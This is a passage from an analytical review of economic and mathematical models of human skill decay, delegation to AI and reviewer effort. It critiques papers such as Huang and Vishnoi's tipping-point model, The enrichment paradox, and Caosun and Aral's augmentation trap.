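The AI's error rate does not appear in this equation, so effort no longer collapses as the AI improves. For example, if the catch rate equals effort e and the disutility of effort is e²/2, the worker chooses e = ρ × (value of the bonus).

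Much of the saving comes from paying for corrections rather than for correct results. A bounty for each real error a reviewer catches would also average $1 per task. But if the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the bounty would have to be $1,250, and a reviewer would earn it about once in 1,250 tasks. Most people would dislike such irregular income. Planted errors let the employer pay smaller amounts more often.

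The scheme has several practical limits:

- **Disguise.** Workers must choose their effort without knowing which errors are planted. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, people will learn to look only for the planted kind.
- **Control of the AI.** An employer who cannot alter the AI's output has to add tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, which changes the mix of work.
- **Size of the bonus.** If even a quick look has a cost, a small bonus may produce no effort at all.
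- **False alarms.** In a job where people only accept or reject, someone could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. The employer would also have to penalise false alarms.

Holstein and colleagues' experiment shows how much the details of a bonus can matter. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with help from an AI. The control group earned 6p for each correct answer. The other two groups earned 3p, plus a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves.

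| Bonus | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p on any image | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 6p, only where the AI had low confidence | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The general bonus led people to rush through more images with slightly lower accuracy. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and people got through fewer images. The experiment rewarded independent work rather than finding planted errors, so it is only indirect evidence about Yin and colleagues' scheme.

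### When reviewers misjudge the error rate

Reviewers in most of these models know the error rate ε, but real reviewers have to guess it. In the rational-inattention example, a reviewer who thinks the rate is 2% when it is really 10% checks nothing and lets through 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs, compared with 28 if they had known the true rate. A reviewer who thinks the rate is 10% when it is really 2% catches 14 of the 20 errors but sends back 43 good outputs. With these stakes, the false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching the errors, so the effort is wasted.

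Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model how misjudging an AI's ability affects workers' output as the AI improves. Workers divide limited time between projects and spend less on each one if they think the AI is more capable. When they judge the AI correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because they put the time saved into more projects. When they underestimate it, output still rises, but more slowly. When they overestimate it, they spend too little time on each project, and over some range a better AI lowers total output.

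Even when people know how often an AI fails, a better AI may not increase output if they don't use the effort it saves for more work. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a person knows the AI's failure rate but chooses their effort before finding out whether it will fail this time. They put in less effort when the AI is more capable, so they are less prepared when it does fail. Even with skill held fixed, this can cancel the gain in output from the better AI. The person still benefits because they have chosen to do less work.

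Experience does not always correct a mistaken belief. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. A reviewer who has stopped checking gets even less evidence to learn from. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan show that people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't test it enough.

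Planted errors do not solve this problem, because they measure the reviewer's catch rate, not the AI's error rate. To estimate ε, someone has to thoroughly check a random sample of the AI's outputs, including ones that look fine. If 300 such outputs contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. The reviewer with a threshold of 3.2% would then be justified in not checking, but one with twice as much at stake and a threshold of 0.16% would need a sample several times larger.

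## Models in which reliance and skill change together

The economic models of review effort hold skill fixed. Three models from 2026 let it change, so that how much work people hand over to AI affects their later skill, which in turn affects how much they hand over. All three can produce a tipping point, though for different reasons. None of them includes the catch rate, so they model the loss of a skill that reviewers need but not the review itself.

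### One person, two equations

Huang and Vishnoi consider someone who faces many similar tasks, does some alone, gives the rest to an AI and gets feedback on both. Two rate equations describe how skill and delegation change:

dS/dt = S(1 − S) × [(1 − D)(1 − S) − ΔDS]

dD/dt = κD(1 − D) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − D)(1 − S) represents learning. People learn from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn more when they are less skilled because they make bigger mistakes. The term ΔDS represents decay, which grows with the share of work they hand over and with their current skill. Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning.

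In the second equation, (1 − S)² measures how far the person's own work falls short of perfect, and (1 − A)² measures the same for the AI. Delegation rises when the AI's work is better and falls when the person's is better, at a speed set by κ. The factors S(1 − S) and D(1 − D) slow all change in S and D near 0 and 1, which keeps both within that range. Huang and Vishnoi chose these factors for mathematical convenience and do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

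If an employer fixes D, only the first equation matters. Skill stops changing when learning and decay cancel, which happens at:

S = (1 − D) / (1 − D + ΔD)

With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates 10% of their work ends up with a skill of 0.82, and someone who always delegates 30% ends up at 0.54, whatever skill they started with.

When people choose D themselves, both equations have to balance at once. Delegation holds steady only if S = A. Putting that into the first equation gives the point where skill holds steady too:

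S = A, D = (1 − A) / (1 − A + ΔA)

With Δ = 2, D at this point is 0.33 for an AI with A = 0.5 and 0.05 for an AI with A = 0.9. This equilibrium is unstable. If skill slips just below A, the person delegates more and practises less, so skill falls further. If skill rises just above A, the person takes work back and improves. The only stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

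The boundary between them passes through this point, and Huang and Vishnoi give an approximate formula for the rest of it. With A = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, someone with a skill of 0.2 tips towards full delegation if they start by delegating more than about 6% of their work. The limit is about 24% at a skill of 0.4 and 62% at 0.8. Someone at 0.8 is much better than the AI and at first takes work back, but if they begin with 70% delegated, their skill drops below the AI's before they have taken back enough.

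### Two people on either side of the boundary

The table shows two people who both start with a skill of 0.4. One delegates 20% of their work at first and the other 30%. The last column shows someone with the same starting skill who never uses AI. The figures come from solving the equations numerically, and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Skill (starts at 20%) | Delegated | Skill (starts at 30%) | Delegated | Skill without AI |
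|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.43 | 41% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 22% | 0.39 | 55% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 15% | 0.29 | 78% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 8% | 0.18 | 96% | 0.86 |

Both people improve at first and both delegate more, because the AI is still better than they are. The first person reaches the AI's level at about time 2 and then starts taking work back. The second person's skill peaks at 0.43, and by then that person practises too little to keep it. At time 1 both people's skill is still rising, so an employer who looked only at that would not see a problem with either of them.

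The quality of the work can hide the problem for longer. At the start, the second person's combined output, measured by its average squared shortfall from perfect, is about 9% better than it would be without AI. This advantage disappears after about a quarter of a time unit, because someone practising alone soon overtakes such a mediocre AI. With A = 0.9, the advantage lasts until nearly time 11, when the person without AI reaches a skill of 0.9. By then the AI user's own skill is below 0.1. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts worse than the AI always ends up behind where they would have been without it, although the gap shrinks towards zero for those who return to full skill.

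More people also cross the boundary when the AI is better. People keep delegating more while the AI is better than they are, so a higher A gives them longer to lose practice before they can overtake it. For a person with a skill of 0.4, raising A from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the tipping point from 24% delegation to less than 1%.

But better AI also reduces the damage to the work. Someone who has lost all skill and delegates everything produces what the AI produces. The shortfall is 0.25 if A = 0.5 and 0.01 if A = 0.9, compared with 0.36 for the same person's unaided work at the start. While the AI keeps working, better AI makes dependence more likely but less harmful. The harm comes when the AI fails or somebody has to check its work, and the equations include neither situation.

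### Changing the assumptions

Huang and Vishnoi tried many variations, mostly in simulations, and kept finding two outcomes with a boundary between them. Adding random noise to people's judgement of the AI blurred the boundary slightly. Splitting skill into two parts that decay at different speeds turned the boundary from a line into a surface. Some of the other changes are more informative:

- **Learning from the AI.** If people learn by studying the AI's output, their skill no longer falls to zero under full delegation. When this learning is as strong as decay, it settles at half of the AI's level, or 0.45 for A = 0.9. The same effect pulls down people who are better than the AI.
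- **An AI that improves.** The boundary moves as A rises, so someone who was safely on the high-skill side can end up on the other side without having changed their habits.
- **An AI that depends on its user.** If a skilled person gets better results from the AI, beginners have less reason to delegate. In the extreme case where AI-assisted work is only as good as its user, the pull towards delegation disappears.
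- **Faster reactions.** A higher κ makes people who are worse than the AI more likely to tip, because they hand over work sooner. It protects people who are better than the AI, because they take work back sooner.
- **A cost of delegating.** If people count a cost against each delegated task, the AI influences them as a weaker one would. A cost of 0.15 makes an AI with A = 0.9 as tempting as one with A = 0.6, and moves the balancing point from 5% delegated to 25%.

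Every variation assumes that people move work towards whoever seems to do it better. The checks therefore show that the result holds when the mathematics changes, but they do not test whether people follow this rule. Bainbridge's night-shift operators did not follow it when they switched their plant to manual control.

Huang and Vishnoi describe how to test the model. Researchers would record how much each person delegates over time and regularly give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The tasks need to be random because people may otherwise do the easy ones themselves and delegate the rest, which would make their skill look higher than it is. The researchers could then estimate Δ, κ and A, work out which side of the boundary each person is on, and see whether people on different sides diverge. It would count against the model if the estimated side did not predict later skill, or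 if the boundary did not move when the AI improved. Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the procedure only with invented data.

### The claimed threshold at 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* makes a bolder claim: people keep most of their skill until AI capability reaches about 0.85, and beyond that it collapses. With the paper's baseline values, its equations are:

dS/dt = 0.05(S + 0.01)(1 − S)(1 − D) − 0.03SD

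dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [0.5(A − S) + 0.5D]

In the first equation, learning again raises skill and decay lowers it. The final term in the second equation, 0.5D, adds social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do. Being better than the AI is therefore no longer enough to make someone take work back. At A = 0.85, the balancing point is a skill of about 0.94, with 9% of work delegated.

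The paper reports a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation between them and the AI unavailable in 5% of steps. Average skill at the end was above 0.80 when A was 0.80, 0.59 when A was 0.85, 0.16 when A was 0.90 and 0.05 when A was 0.95. The paper defines the threshold as the value of A at which average final skill falls most steeply.

In the equations, 0.85 is not a special value. Full skill with no delegation is a stable steady state for every A below 1 and loses stability only at 1. *The enrichment paradox* attributes the collapse at the lower value to random fluctuations that push individuals over the boundary. But its supplement reports a threshold of about 0.85 both with and without these fluctuations, so they cannot be the main cause.

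The starting point is a better explanation. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their work. As A rises, the boundary moves past that starting point, and people who start there end up delegating everything. When the two equations are solved without noise, starting from S = 0.8 and D = 0.1, this happens once A passes about 0.74. Unlike the printed equations, the simulations include occasional AI failures and a "scope" of 0.7, the share of tasks that the AI can do. Both reduce reliance and could explain why the simulated threshold is higher.

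People with a better start are safe at the same level of AI. With A = 0.85, someone who starts at S = 0.95 and D = 0.02 reaches full skill in the model. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the paper varied the learning rate, the decay rate, social pressure and scope, but these checks did not vary the starting values. The figure of 0.85 therefore applies to one imagined population, and a workforce of experts or beginners would have a different threshold.

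This also weakens the paper's comparison with real AI systems. The paper divides each system's scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the scores of human experts, and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 0.86 in March 2023, which would put it just over the threshold, and GPT-4.1 scores 0.96 in April 2025. Even if test scores were a good measure of A, showing that users had crossed a boundary would also require information about their skill and habits.

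The claim that the collapse is irreversible has a similar problem. *The enrichment paradox* estimates that someone with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to get back to a skill level of 0.5. Solving the paper's own equation gives about 92 steps, and a separate analysis in the paper reports a recovery time of 78. Losing skill takes about as long as regaining it, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation also takes 92 steps.

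### One data point per field

To connect the model to real people, *The enrichment paradox* estimates a decay rate for each of four fields. It takes one reported decline from each and applies this formula:

decay rate = −ln(1 − share of skill lost) / time

| Field | What the original study found | How the paper reads it | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Exam scores 17% lower after using a chatbot | 17% lost over 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
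| Colonoscopy | Adenoma detection rate 21% lower in relative terms | 21% lost over 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation | Correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory | 30% lost over 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Aviation | 38% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks | 38% lost over 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The formula has one adjustable rate and is fitted to one number, so it always fits perfectly. It would fit just as well if the true decline were a straight line or had stopped after a week. The same equations work in four fields, but this is uninformative because they could not have failed in any of them. The paper acknowledges that the fits leave no data for a test, but argues that the result across fields is still informative.

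The inputs are also doubtful. The students were still learning the skill, so they had not lost 17% of it. The fall in adenoma detection may have other causes. The 30% loss cannot be derived from a correlation alone, which measures only how closely GPS use and memory are related.

For its aviation figure, *The enrichment paradox* treats the share of pilots who failed as the average share of skill lost. Suppose 100 pilots have each lost a tenth of their skill, and 38 of them were close enough to the pass mark to drop below it. The failure rate would be 38%, but the average loss would be 10%. The paper justifies its method on the grounds that nearly all the pilots would have passed before. In that case we could infer from the failure rate how many pilots had got worse, but not by how much.

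The paper also says that the four rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that figure comes from comparing a rate per session with a rate per month. When all the rates are expressed per month, the colonoscopy rate is more than 40 times the aviation rate.

### School test scores and the internet

The paper's larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Each country's internet use stands in for D. The model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores and, by the paper's count, has only three adjustable parameters.

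This is a weak test of a theory about AI dependence. Using the internet is very different from handing mathematics over to AI, and most of these scores predate widely available chatbots. Schools also changed in many other ways over those two decades. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, so 17 of the 28 lost points came in the period that included the pandemic. *The enrichment paradox* points out that the decline began before the pandemic and was steeper in countries with more internet use, but says that it cannot establish the cause.

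Counting only three parameters also favours the paper's model. The paper compares models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Its own model has a BIC of 521, against 541 for a separate straight line in each country and 547 for exponential decline. But a rate equation also needs a starting score for each country, since countries such as Finland and Indonesia started at different levels. Counting those 15 starting scores as parameters would raise the model's BIC to about 590, which is worse than both alternatives.

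Most importantly, the test leaves out the feedback, because the paper fitted only the skill equation and took D from the internet data. A country's falling skill therefore could not increase its reliance. With D set from outside, the equation has a single steady state and cannot tip, so even a perfect fit would support only the idea that skill falls with use. The paper says current evidence supports its decay rates but not the tipping point, and calls the threshold a hypothesis. Its claim about the decay rates seems too strong, given how it obtained them.

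### A population that copies success

The models so far either track one person's skill or treat skill as much the same for everyone. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates thousands of people who each either work alone or use AI for everything, so D is the share of people who use AI. Someone who works alone earns S, which is 1 for a fully skilled person. An AI user earns B − cD, where B is what AI-assisted work is worth when hardly anyone else uses AI, and cD is a penalty for unoriginality. The penalty grows as more people use AI because their work, made with the same tools, looks more alike.

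People who work alone improve towards a skill of 1, while AI users decline towards η, the skill that a person retains under constant AI use. Occasionally, each person compares their earnings with those of another person chosen at random and tends to copy whoever earns more. Copying can be a mistake, since a beginner who copies a highly skilled solo worker will earn much less than that worker. People also occasionally switch between working alone and using AI at random, at a rate m.

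If everyone's skill stays close to the average, two equations describe the population:

dS/dt = v × [1 − (1 − η)D − S]

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [B − cD − S] + m(1 − 2D)

Here v is the speed at which skill adjusts. There are two stable steady states, for some values of B, only if:

(1 − η) − c > 8m

The first term, 1 − η, is how much value unaided work loses when everyone uses AI and skills have faded. The second, c, is how much value AI-assisted work loses because everyone is doing it. A tipping point can occur only if the first loss is clearly bigger than the second.

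The condition holds easily when c = 0.25, m = 0.002 and no skill is retained. The population then shows hysteresis. If B rises slowly, few people use AI until B reaches about 0.93, when nearly everybody switches to it. If B later falls, they don't switch back until it drops to about 0.33.

With the same values of c and m, the second steady state disappears once AI users keep at least 73% of full skill, for example because they still practise as part of AI-assisted work. With η = 0.75, the share of people using AI still rises steeply, from about 2% when B = 0.9 to about 98% when B = 1.1. This change reverses if B falls again, and average skill drops only to about 0.75.

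The 73% figure depends heavily on the penalty for unoriginality. Without it, AI users would have to keep more than 98% of their skill for the tipping point to disappear. Originality matters in advertising or fiction, but a correct X-ray reading is no less valuable when other hospitals' readings are also correct. Huang and Vishnoi's model has no such penalty, which helps explain why the second outcome persisted even when people learned from the AI. Full delegation leaves people below the AI's level, so without the penalty they have no reason to take work back.

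### How long people stick with their choice

The simple version exaggerates the danger when people seldom change their minds. People who work alone for years stay skilled however many others use AI, so working alone remains worthwhile. Frigerio and colleagues capture this with a ratio, ρ, which is the speed at which skill adjusts divided by the speed at which people switch. In the equation for D, the average skill of the whole population gives way to the skill of those who work alone:

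S of people working alone = 1 − (1 − η)D / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is close to 0, people switch so often that both groups have nearly the same skill. When ρ is 1, the range of B with two steady states shrinks from 0.33–0.92 to 0.79–0.96, and AI users need to retain only about 47% of full skill for the range to disappear. When ρ is above about 2.8, the range disappears even if AI users retain no skill. At that value, people keep to their choice for roughly four times as long as an unpractised skill takes to fall by half.

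When persistence (ρ) is large, most people have either nearly full skill or very little, whereas when it is small, most are near the middle. Average skill can be the same in both cases, so a manager who tracked only the average would not know whether anyone could still do the work unaided. A few experts may be more useful as a fallback than a whole staff with middling skill.

Frigerio and colleagues also found that making AI output more varied has the awkward side effect of reducing the penalty c, one of the limits on AI use. When they cut c from 0.25 to 0.10 with ρ = 1, the value of B at which people adopt AI hardly changed, but the value at which they give it up fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

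Their formulas closely matched simulations of 4,000 people. This confirms the mathematics, but they chose the values of B, c, η and m rather than estimating them from data. Once a population reaches a steady state, the skill gap between the two groups should equal the variance of skill divided by (1 − η)D(1 − D). In principle, researchers could easily test this with a single survey of AI use and unaided skill, if they also knew how much skill constant AI users retain.

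### When AI is better than the best people

All three models cap human skill at 1 and assume that practice alone will eventually get a person there. In the first two, a tipping point also requires A to be below 1, so anyone who practises for long enough will beat the AI. That is a strong assumption, because many people stop improving well short of the best in their field, and AI has already passed the best people at some tasks. Four of the five AI systems in *The enrichment paradox* match or beat human experts on the medical exam, but the paper caps the ratio at 1, so its figures do not show by how much.

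If nobody can become better than the AI, Huang and Vishnoi's tipping point disappears. Delegation falls only when a person's work is better than the AI's, so in this case it never falls, and everyone who starts using the AI ends up delegating everything, whatever their skill. This can happen even with an AI that is far from superhuman. If someone's skill levels off at 0.7 however much they practise, an AI with A = 0.8 is enough. *The enrichment paradox* reaches the same result at A = 1, where full delegation becomes the only stable outcome.

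The warning about early gains and later losses also changes, because it assumed that a person working without AI would eventually outperform the AI. If that never happens, full delegation gives permanently better work. Skill is then certain to decline in the models, but the person loses only the ability to work without the AI.

Frigerio and colleagues' model allows more people to keep working without AI. If B is above 1, AI-assisted work initially earns more than a fully skilled person working alone. Nearly everyone then uses AI if the penalty for unoriginality is small, but if the penalty is large, AI use stops spreading when its advantage is gone, and some people continue to work alone. A tipping point can return if the penalty rises steeply at first and then levels off. In one example with B = 1.28, the population can settle with either about 12% or about 97% of people using AI.

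An organisation could also require people to keep practising, or have them practise because it wants a fallback, and some people would go on doing work they enjoy. None of these reasons requires people to outperform the AI. A reviewer can also be useful without outperforming it, because someone whose own work is worse than the AI's can still catch some of its errors if the two tend to go wrong on different tasks. All three models leave this out because they assign each task either to a person or to the AI and don't reward anyone for catching a mistake. Comparing S with A therefore understates what a person's skill is worth.

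## Models in which firms and workers knowingly let skill decline

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, workers hand each task to whoever does it better today, without considering how this will affect their skill. If real workers behaved this way, a warning might be enough to prevent the decline. The decision-makers in Caosun and Aral's model already know exactly how fast AI use will erode a worker's skill. They weigh the loss against the extra output and often accept it.

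### More output now, less skill later

In this model, D is the share of work that the worker does with AI, and full skill is 1:

output = (1 − D) × S + D × (α + βS − γD)

The first term is what the worker produces without AI, and the second is what they produce with it. The AI's contribution includes a part that does not depend on expertise, α, and a part that does, βS. The γ term represents diminishing returns, which arise because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Both α and β depend on how the AI is used, so the same system can have different values in different jobs. Filling in report templates has a high α and a low β, while working out a client's strategy has the reverse.

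Skill changes at this rate, with time in years:

change in S = k × (1 − D − S)

The constant k sets the speed of both learning and forgetting, and skill settles at 1 − D. The decision-maker adds up all future output, giving less weight to later years. With a *discount rate*, r, of 0.1, output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today. A fully skilled worker who never uses AI has a discounted lifetime output of 1/r, or 10.

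The simplest case is β = 1, in which AI helps experts and novices equally and output is S + αD − γD². Suppose k = 0.3, r = 0.1 and γ = 1. An extra unit of skill is then worth 1/(r + k) = 2.5 in future output. Each unit of AI use slows the growth of skill by 0.3, which reduces future output by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. AI is therefore worth adopting only if α is above 0.75, and the best D is then (α − 0.75)/2.

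At α = 1, the decision-maker chooses D = 0.125. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11, then falls as skill declines. It drops below 1 after about seven years and eventually settles at 0.984, with skill at 0.875. Caosun and Aral call this permanent loss of productivity *steady-state loss*. Adopting AI was still right by the decision-maker's own standard, because the lifetime total is 10.16 with AI and 10 without it.

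Giving up AI at that point would not help either. Output would fall immediately from 0.984 to 0.875, and it would take another seven years to rebuild enough skill to exceed 0.984 again. Total output from that point on would be 9.69 without AI and 9.84 with it.

With these values, steady-state loss occurs when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. The loss peaks at 1.6%, when α = 1, but it can be larger if returns diminish more slowly. With γ = 0.15 and α = 1.1, the decision-maker hands over everything, skill falls to zero, and output ends at 0.95.

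The loss depends on impatience. The range of α that produces it has width 2r/(r + k), which shrinks to zero as r approaches zero, because someone who cared as much about the distant future as about today would never accept a permanent loss in exchange for a temporary gain.

### When the manager decides

A worker who decides for themselves whether to use AI cannot end up worse off by their own standard, since they could have refused it. They can end up worse off when somebody else decides. Caosun and Aral define the *augmentation trap* as a case in which AI use lowers the worker's lifetime total, discounted at the worker's own rate, below what it would have been without AI.

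A manager who expects to move on in three years might have a discount rate of 0.33, compared with 0.1 for a worker planning a ten-year career. In the example with α = 1, this gives:

| Who decides | Work done with AI | Long-run skill | Long-run output | Worker's lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| The worker | 12.5% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| The manager | 26% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9.97 |

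The manager's choice here falls just inside the trap, but an impatient manager does not always go that far. In Caosun and Aral's own illustration, with α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, the manager sets D at 0.26 where the worker would choose 0.14, and skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. The worker's lifetime total is still about 10.07, so the manager's choice removes most of the worker's gain from AI without leaving the worker worse off than at the start.

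Skill can also benefit workers in ways the firm ignores, such as by helping them change jobs, work on side projects or understand things independently. If the firm is as patient as the worker and sets D at 12.5%, the worker is in the trap when skill is worth more to them outside the job than a sixth of what it produces in the job. At exactly a sixth, the worker would have chosen a D of only about 6%. In Caosun and Aral's example, a software engineer has more reason to protect a portable skill in a city full of employers than in a company town. They suggest linking managers' bonuses to how their workers' skills later develop, much as some firms delay or claw back executive pay.

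Workers can also be impatient. A worker whose promotion depends on this quarter's output may use more AI than is good for their career.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, describe a conflict over effort instead of skill. They assume that AI makes adequate work much easier but excellent work only a little easier. Firms then have to pay more to get people to work carefully, because putting in less effort has become more attractive.

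For example, suppose careful work always produces $100 of value and costs the worker $20 of effort, while careless work succeeds 60% of the time and costs $10. The worker is paid only for success, so they will work carefully if the pay is at least ($20 − $10)/0.4, or $25, which leaves the firm $75. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of careful work to $19 and the cost of careless work to $1. The firm would have to pay $45 for careful work and would keep $55, so it settles for careless work, which costs it $1 on average and leaves it $59. The worker's surplus falls from $5 to nothing, and the firm loses $16.

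Workers may still adopt the AI if the choice is theirs, because it makes their work easier under any given contract. In this model, jobs that demand judgement, checking and responsibility for quality disappear. Fahn and colleagues do not model skill, but those jobs would also give people the most practice at catching an AI's mistakes.

### When experts and novices drift apart

Whether AI widens or narrows differences in skill depends on β. If β is above 1, skilled workers gain the most from AI and use it the most. Heavy use then erodes their skill, which makes them use AI less, so workers with the same potential all end up at the same level. If β is below 1, the least skilled workers gain the most and use AI the most, which sets off the same feedback as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. If the feedback is strong enough, there is again a tipping point, and novices lose all their skill while experts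 reach their full potential.

Caosun and Aral illustrate this with a full skill of 5, β = 0.3, α = 2.5, γ = 1 and k = 0.1. The boundary is at a skill of 1.67, but their formula gives that figure for a decision-maker who puts no value on future skill. A complete novice who discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 would do better to practise, because working without AI gives them a lifetime total of 25, against 15 for delegating everything.

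A manager with a discount rate of 0.33 would reach the opposite conclusion about the same novice, because practising then totals 3.5 and delegating 4.5. In this example, the novice's skill declines only if somebody ignores the future or there is a conflict of interest. With a much better AI, it may decline without either. At α = 4.5, if each person had to pick one level of AI use and keep to it, a patient novice would delegate everything and a patient expert would delegate nothing.

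### A ladder of skill

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* treats how much help the AI gives and how hard the person works as separate variables, whereas Caosun and Aral combine them. People move up a skill level at a rate that rises with their effort, and they drop a level at a constant rate. In the simplest version, output rises with the sum of skill, effort and AI assistance, with diminishing returns. People keep working until the burden of a little more effort would outweigh its benefit. With more assistance, they reach that point at a lower level of effort, so they gain skill more slowly.

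In one of the paper's numerical examples, there are two rungs, with skills of 0 and 1. Output is x/(1 + x), where x is the total input, and each unit of effort costs 0.3. People climb at a rate of 0.01 plus their effort and slip at a rate of 1. If they think only about the present, the equations give these long-run averages:

| AI assistance | Effort on the lower rung | Time on the higher rung | Average output |
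|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 46% | 0.47 |
| 0.37 | 0.46 | 32% | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 19% | 0.48 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 1% | 0.45 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 1% | 0.55 |

Output rises, falls below its level without AI, and rises again once the AI is good enough to make up for the missing skill. At any fixed skill level, more assistance never lowers output. Average output falls because people spend more of their time at the lower skill level.

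Output declines in the middle only if two conditions hold. First, a little more assistance must slow people's climb by a larger percentage than it raises the extra output from the next rung. Second, people must forget fast enough, because otherwise nearly everyone reaches the top. The example easily meets both conditions because people who make no effort learn almost nothing. If they climbed at a rate of 0.84 or more without effort, perhaps by watching the AI work, output would never fall. The customer-support agents who stayed faster during outages may have learned this way.

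Foresight weakens the decline but does not remove it. In the same example, suppose people choose their effort to maximize long-run welfare, defined as average output minus the disutility of effort. Raising assistance from 1.0 to 1.4 still lowers their output from 0.63 to 0.58, and their time on the higher rung falls from 35% to 1%. But their welfare rises from 0.52 to 0.58 because they put in less effort. Better AI cannot make them worse off, since they could always keep working as hard as before. An employer who pays for their time and receives only the output would be worse off. For people who think only about the present, the paper finds that better AI can lower long-run welfare as well as output.

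The paper's model of unreliable AI holds skill fixed and assumes people choose their effort in advance. In this model, better AI can lower output if the returns to extra work diminish at an accelerating rate, as they might in a job with a fixed standard beyond which more work adds nothing. Better AI always raises output if the returns diminish at a slowing rate.

More reliable AI can also reduce output. Suppose an AI either completes a job or fails completely, and doing the job by hand costs 20% of what the job is worth. If the AI works 75% of the time, people do the job themselves to be safe, and the job always gets done. If it works 85% of the time, they leave it to the AI, and 15% of jobs fail.

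### Skilled people practise on the AI's failures

When skill and reliability both matter, a population can split into high-skill and low-skill groups. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* calls this *skill polarisation*. The split depends on skilled people being better at telling whether the AI has failed.

Suppose the AI fails on 20% of jobs and doing a job by hand costs 30% of its value. Novices cannot tell which jobs have failed, and doing every job by hand would cost more than it saved, so they leave them all to the AI and stay novices. Experts can recognise the failures and do those jobs themselves, which keeps them in practice. If everyone could check equally well, most people would cluster around a single level of skill.

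The paper proves that a split can occur for some rates of forgetting and some ladders of skill, but it does not estimate how likely a split is. The mechanism is still important for review, because catching errors gives people practice as well as requiring skill. Experts in the example practise on 20% of jobs. If the AI failed on only 1%, they too would lose most of their practice.

### Passing skill to the next generation

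A profession can lose expertise even if none of its members gets worse at the job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), people work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice does routine tasks for one expert and picks up *tacit knowledge*, the practical judgement that people cannot fully write down. When novices become experts, they are exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.

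Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each working expert needs four novices. Only the best quarter of experts can then find enough novices, so the whole next generation learns from that quarter. If AI takes over half of the routine work, each expert needs only two novices, and the best half of experts can work. Output rises immediately because AI does the routine tasks better and more experts are working. Every novice still has a job, but many now learn from less skilled experts.

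The slowdown can be large. Suppose skill has a long-tailed distribution in which one expert in eight is at least twice as good as the weakest. If there are n novices per expert, skill is multiplied by n^(1/3) each generation, a gain of 59% with four novices and 26% with two. If automation cut the number of novices per expert from four to two but immediately raised output by 50%, output after two generations would still be lower than it would have been without automation.

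Novices would like to prevent this by paying for a place with a top expert, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, because a lender cannot repossess what they learn. They can offer only unpaid work, and AI reduces the value of that work. The top experts therefore take on fewer novices than they would if they received a share of the income their teaching creates. Nobody in the model misjudges anything, but automation can still leave current and future generations worse off overall.

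The effect reverses if AI also lets experts take on more projects. An expert who needs two novices per project but can now supervise two projects again teaches four people. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, since young workers have done relatively badly in occupations more exposed to AI. But that evidence does not show whom those workers learned from, which is what matters in the model. Learning from experts does seem valuable. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 firm in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

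The baseline model ignores what people learn alone and assumes that every routine task teaches equally well. If AI removed only the tasks that teach nothing, the harm would probably be smaller.

### What decision-makers foresee

The models differ most in how far people look ahead:

| Model | What people foresee | Why skill declines or grows more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | Nothing beyond today's performance | The AI is better today |
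| Caosun and Aral | The whole path of skill, with later years counting less | Early gains outweigh later losses |
| *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, main version | Only the present | AI makes effort less worthwhile |
| *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, extension | Future skill as well | People prefer to save effort |
| Ide | Their own future income | Novices cannot pay for the best mentors |

These differences affect which remedies would work. Telling people about skill decay could help those who look only at the present, but not the decision-makers in Caosun and Aral's model, who already know about it. A conflict of interest requires different incentives, and the novices in Ide's model need a way to pay for training or someone else to pay for it.

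### Checking the predictions in firm data

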